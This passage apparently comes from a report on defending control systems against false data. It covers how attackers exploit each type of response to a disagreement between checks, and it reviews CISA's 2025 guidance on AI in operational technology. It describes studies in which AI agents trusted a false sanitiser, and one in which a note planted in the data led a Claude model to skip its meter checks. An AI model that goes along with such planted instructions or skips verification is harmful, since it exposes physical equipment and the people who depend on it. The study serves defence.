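When a cross-check finds a conflict, the controller still has to choose a response. An attacker can exploit each of the four common responses.

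| Response | Example | When it works well | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Railway signals near Gothenburg turned red when two separately written programs disagreed | Standing still is safe | Falsify one source to halt the system |
| Fall back to a simpler mode | The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected if its two programs disagreed for too long, and the crew used backup procedures | The simpler mode doesn't need the disputed data | Keep the system in the less efficient mode |
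| Ask a person | The solar gate passed refused requests to an operator | There is time, and the person has another source | Cause so many alarms that people approve everything |
| Act on the safer value | A lending program uses the lower of two prices | An error in that direction does little harm | Push the supposedly safe value until it does harm |

The railway and aircraft examples come from Knight and Leveson, who point out that on the A310 it was enough to know that something had failed. The controller didn't have to work out which program was right.

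Which value is safer can depend on who bears the loss. Aave's cap on the wstETH rate protected the lending program from inflated collateral, but when the cap was wrong, the borrowers bore the loss. The choice is easier for a voltage limit, because assuming the higher voltage only reduces solar output somewhat.

An approval rule that makes unsafe actions harder to force through also makes safe ones easier to block. Suppose that an action needs approval from $k$ of $n$ sources, and that honest sources always judge correctly. An attacker has to corrupt $k$ sources to force an unsafe action through and $n-k+1$ to block a safe one, so the two numbers always add up to $n+1$. If all five of five sources must approve, an attacker has to corrupt all five to cause an unsafe action but only one to block a safe one. If three approvals are enough, either attack requires corrupting three sources.

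Blocking a decision may also be easier in practice than corrupting it. When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, the malicious agents rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number. Mostly they kept it from agreeing before time ran out, which is enough for an attacker who wants to delay a repair or shut down a factory.

A fallback limits this damage only if it works reasonably well. At the simulated intersection in Cologne, switching to the fixed timetable would have made drivers wait longer than even the largest phantom-car attack did. Switching would still be the better choice if the attack threatened to cause a collision or if the controller's behaviour became unpredictable.

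A system that has to keep running can hold its last safe setting for a short time while it consults a third source. If one source keeps disagreeing with the other two, the operator can inspect it and stop using it, so an attacker who causes repeated stops risks losing access. But the operator shouldn't exclude a source automatically, because an attacker who controls two of the three could make the uncompromised one look faulty, as in the data framing attack on power grids.

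### Whether AI agents check without being told

The results differ, probably mostly because only some of the models had a second source. The Claude models in Xia's trials usually read smart meters on their own initiative. Coding agents accepted the false sanitiser almost every time when they had only the database, but rarely trusted it once Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave them a tool that read the source code.

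Even with a suitable tool, agents don't always check, and a note in the data led one Claude model to skip the meters in some cases. An agent that has to pay for each query, or wait several minutes for a meter reading, may check even less often.

An operator therefore shouldn't count on voluntary checks for dangerous actions. In Xia's trials, a compulsory gate made no difference to careful models but stopped the program that never checked anything. The gate still needs an independent source, or it will enforce the same mistake every time.

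### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as power plants and waterworks. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models may be unreliable or invent information. They also ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices.

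Several of its recommendations apply directly to false data:

- Train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.
- Set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and make sure staff keep the skills to run it by hand.
- Log the AI system's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can trace a decision to the data behind it.
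- Know how often the system raises false alarms compared with how often real faults occur.
- Send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to it.

CISA and its partners also want operators to test AI systems away from live equipment first, and to require suppliers to disclose any AI features in their products and the conditions under which customers can switch them off.

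The advice on fallbacks is sound, and an operator could apply it without knowing which kind of attack to expect. The advice on human involvement offers weaker protection against false data, because a person who sees only the AI system's inputs may approve the system's mistake. Other sensors would help, but the guidance includes no way to tell whether a sensor is independent, so a second thermometer on the same network would qualify.

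All the measures are voluntary. An operator who adopts them would still have to trace which instruments, networks and records each alternative sensor depends on. That work takes time, and someone has to repeat it whenever the equipment changes.
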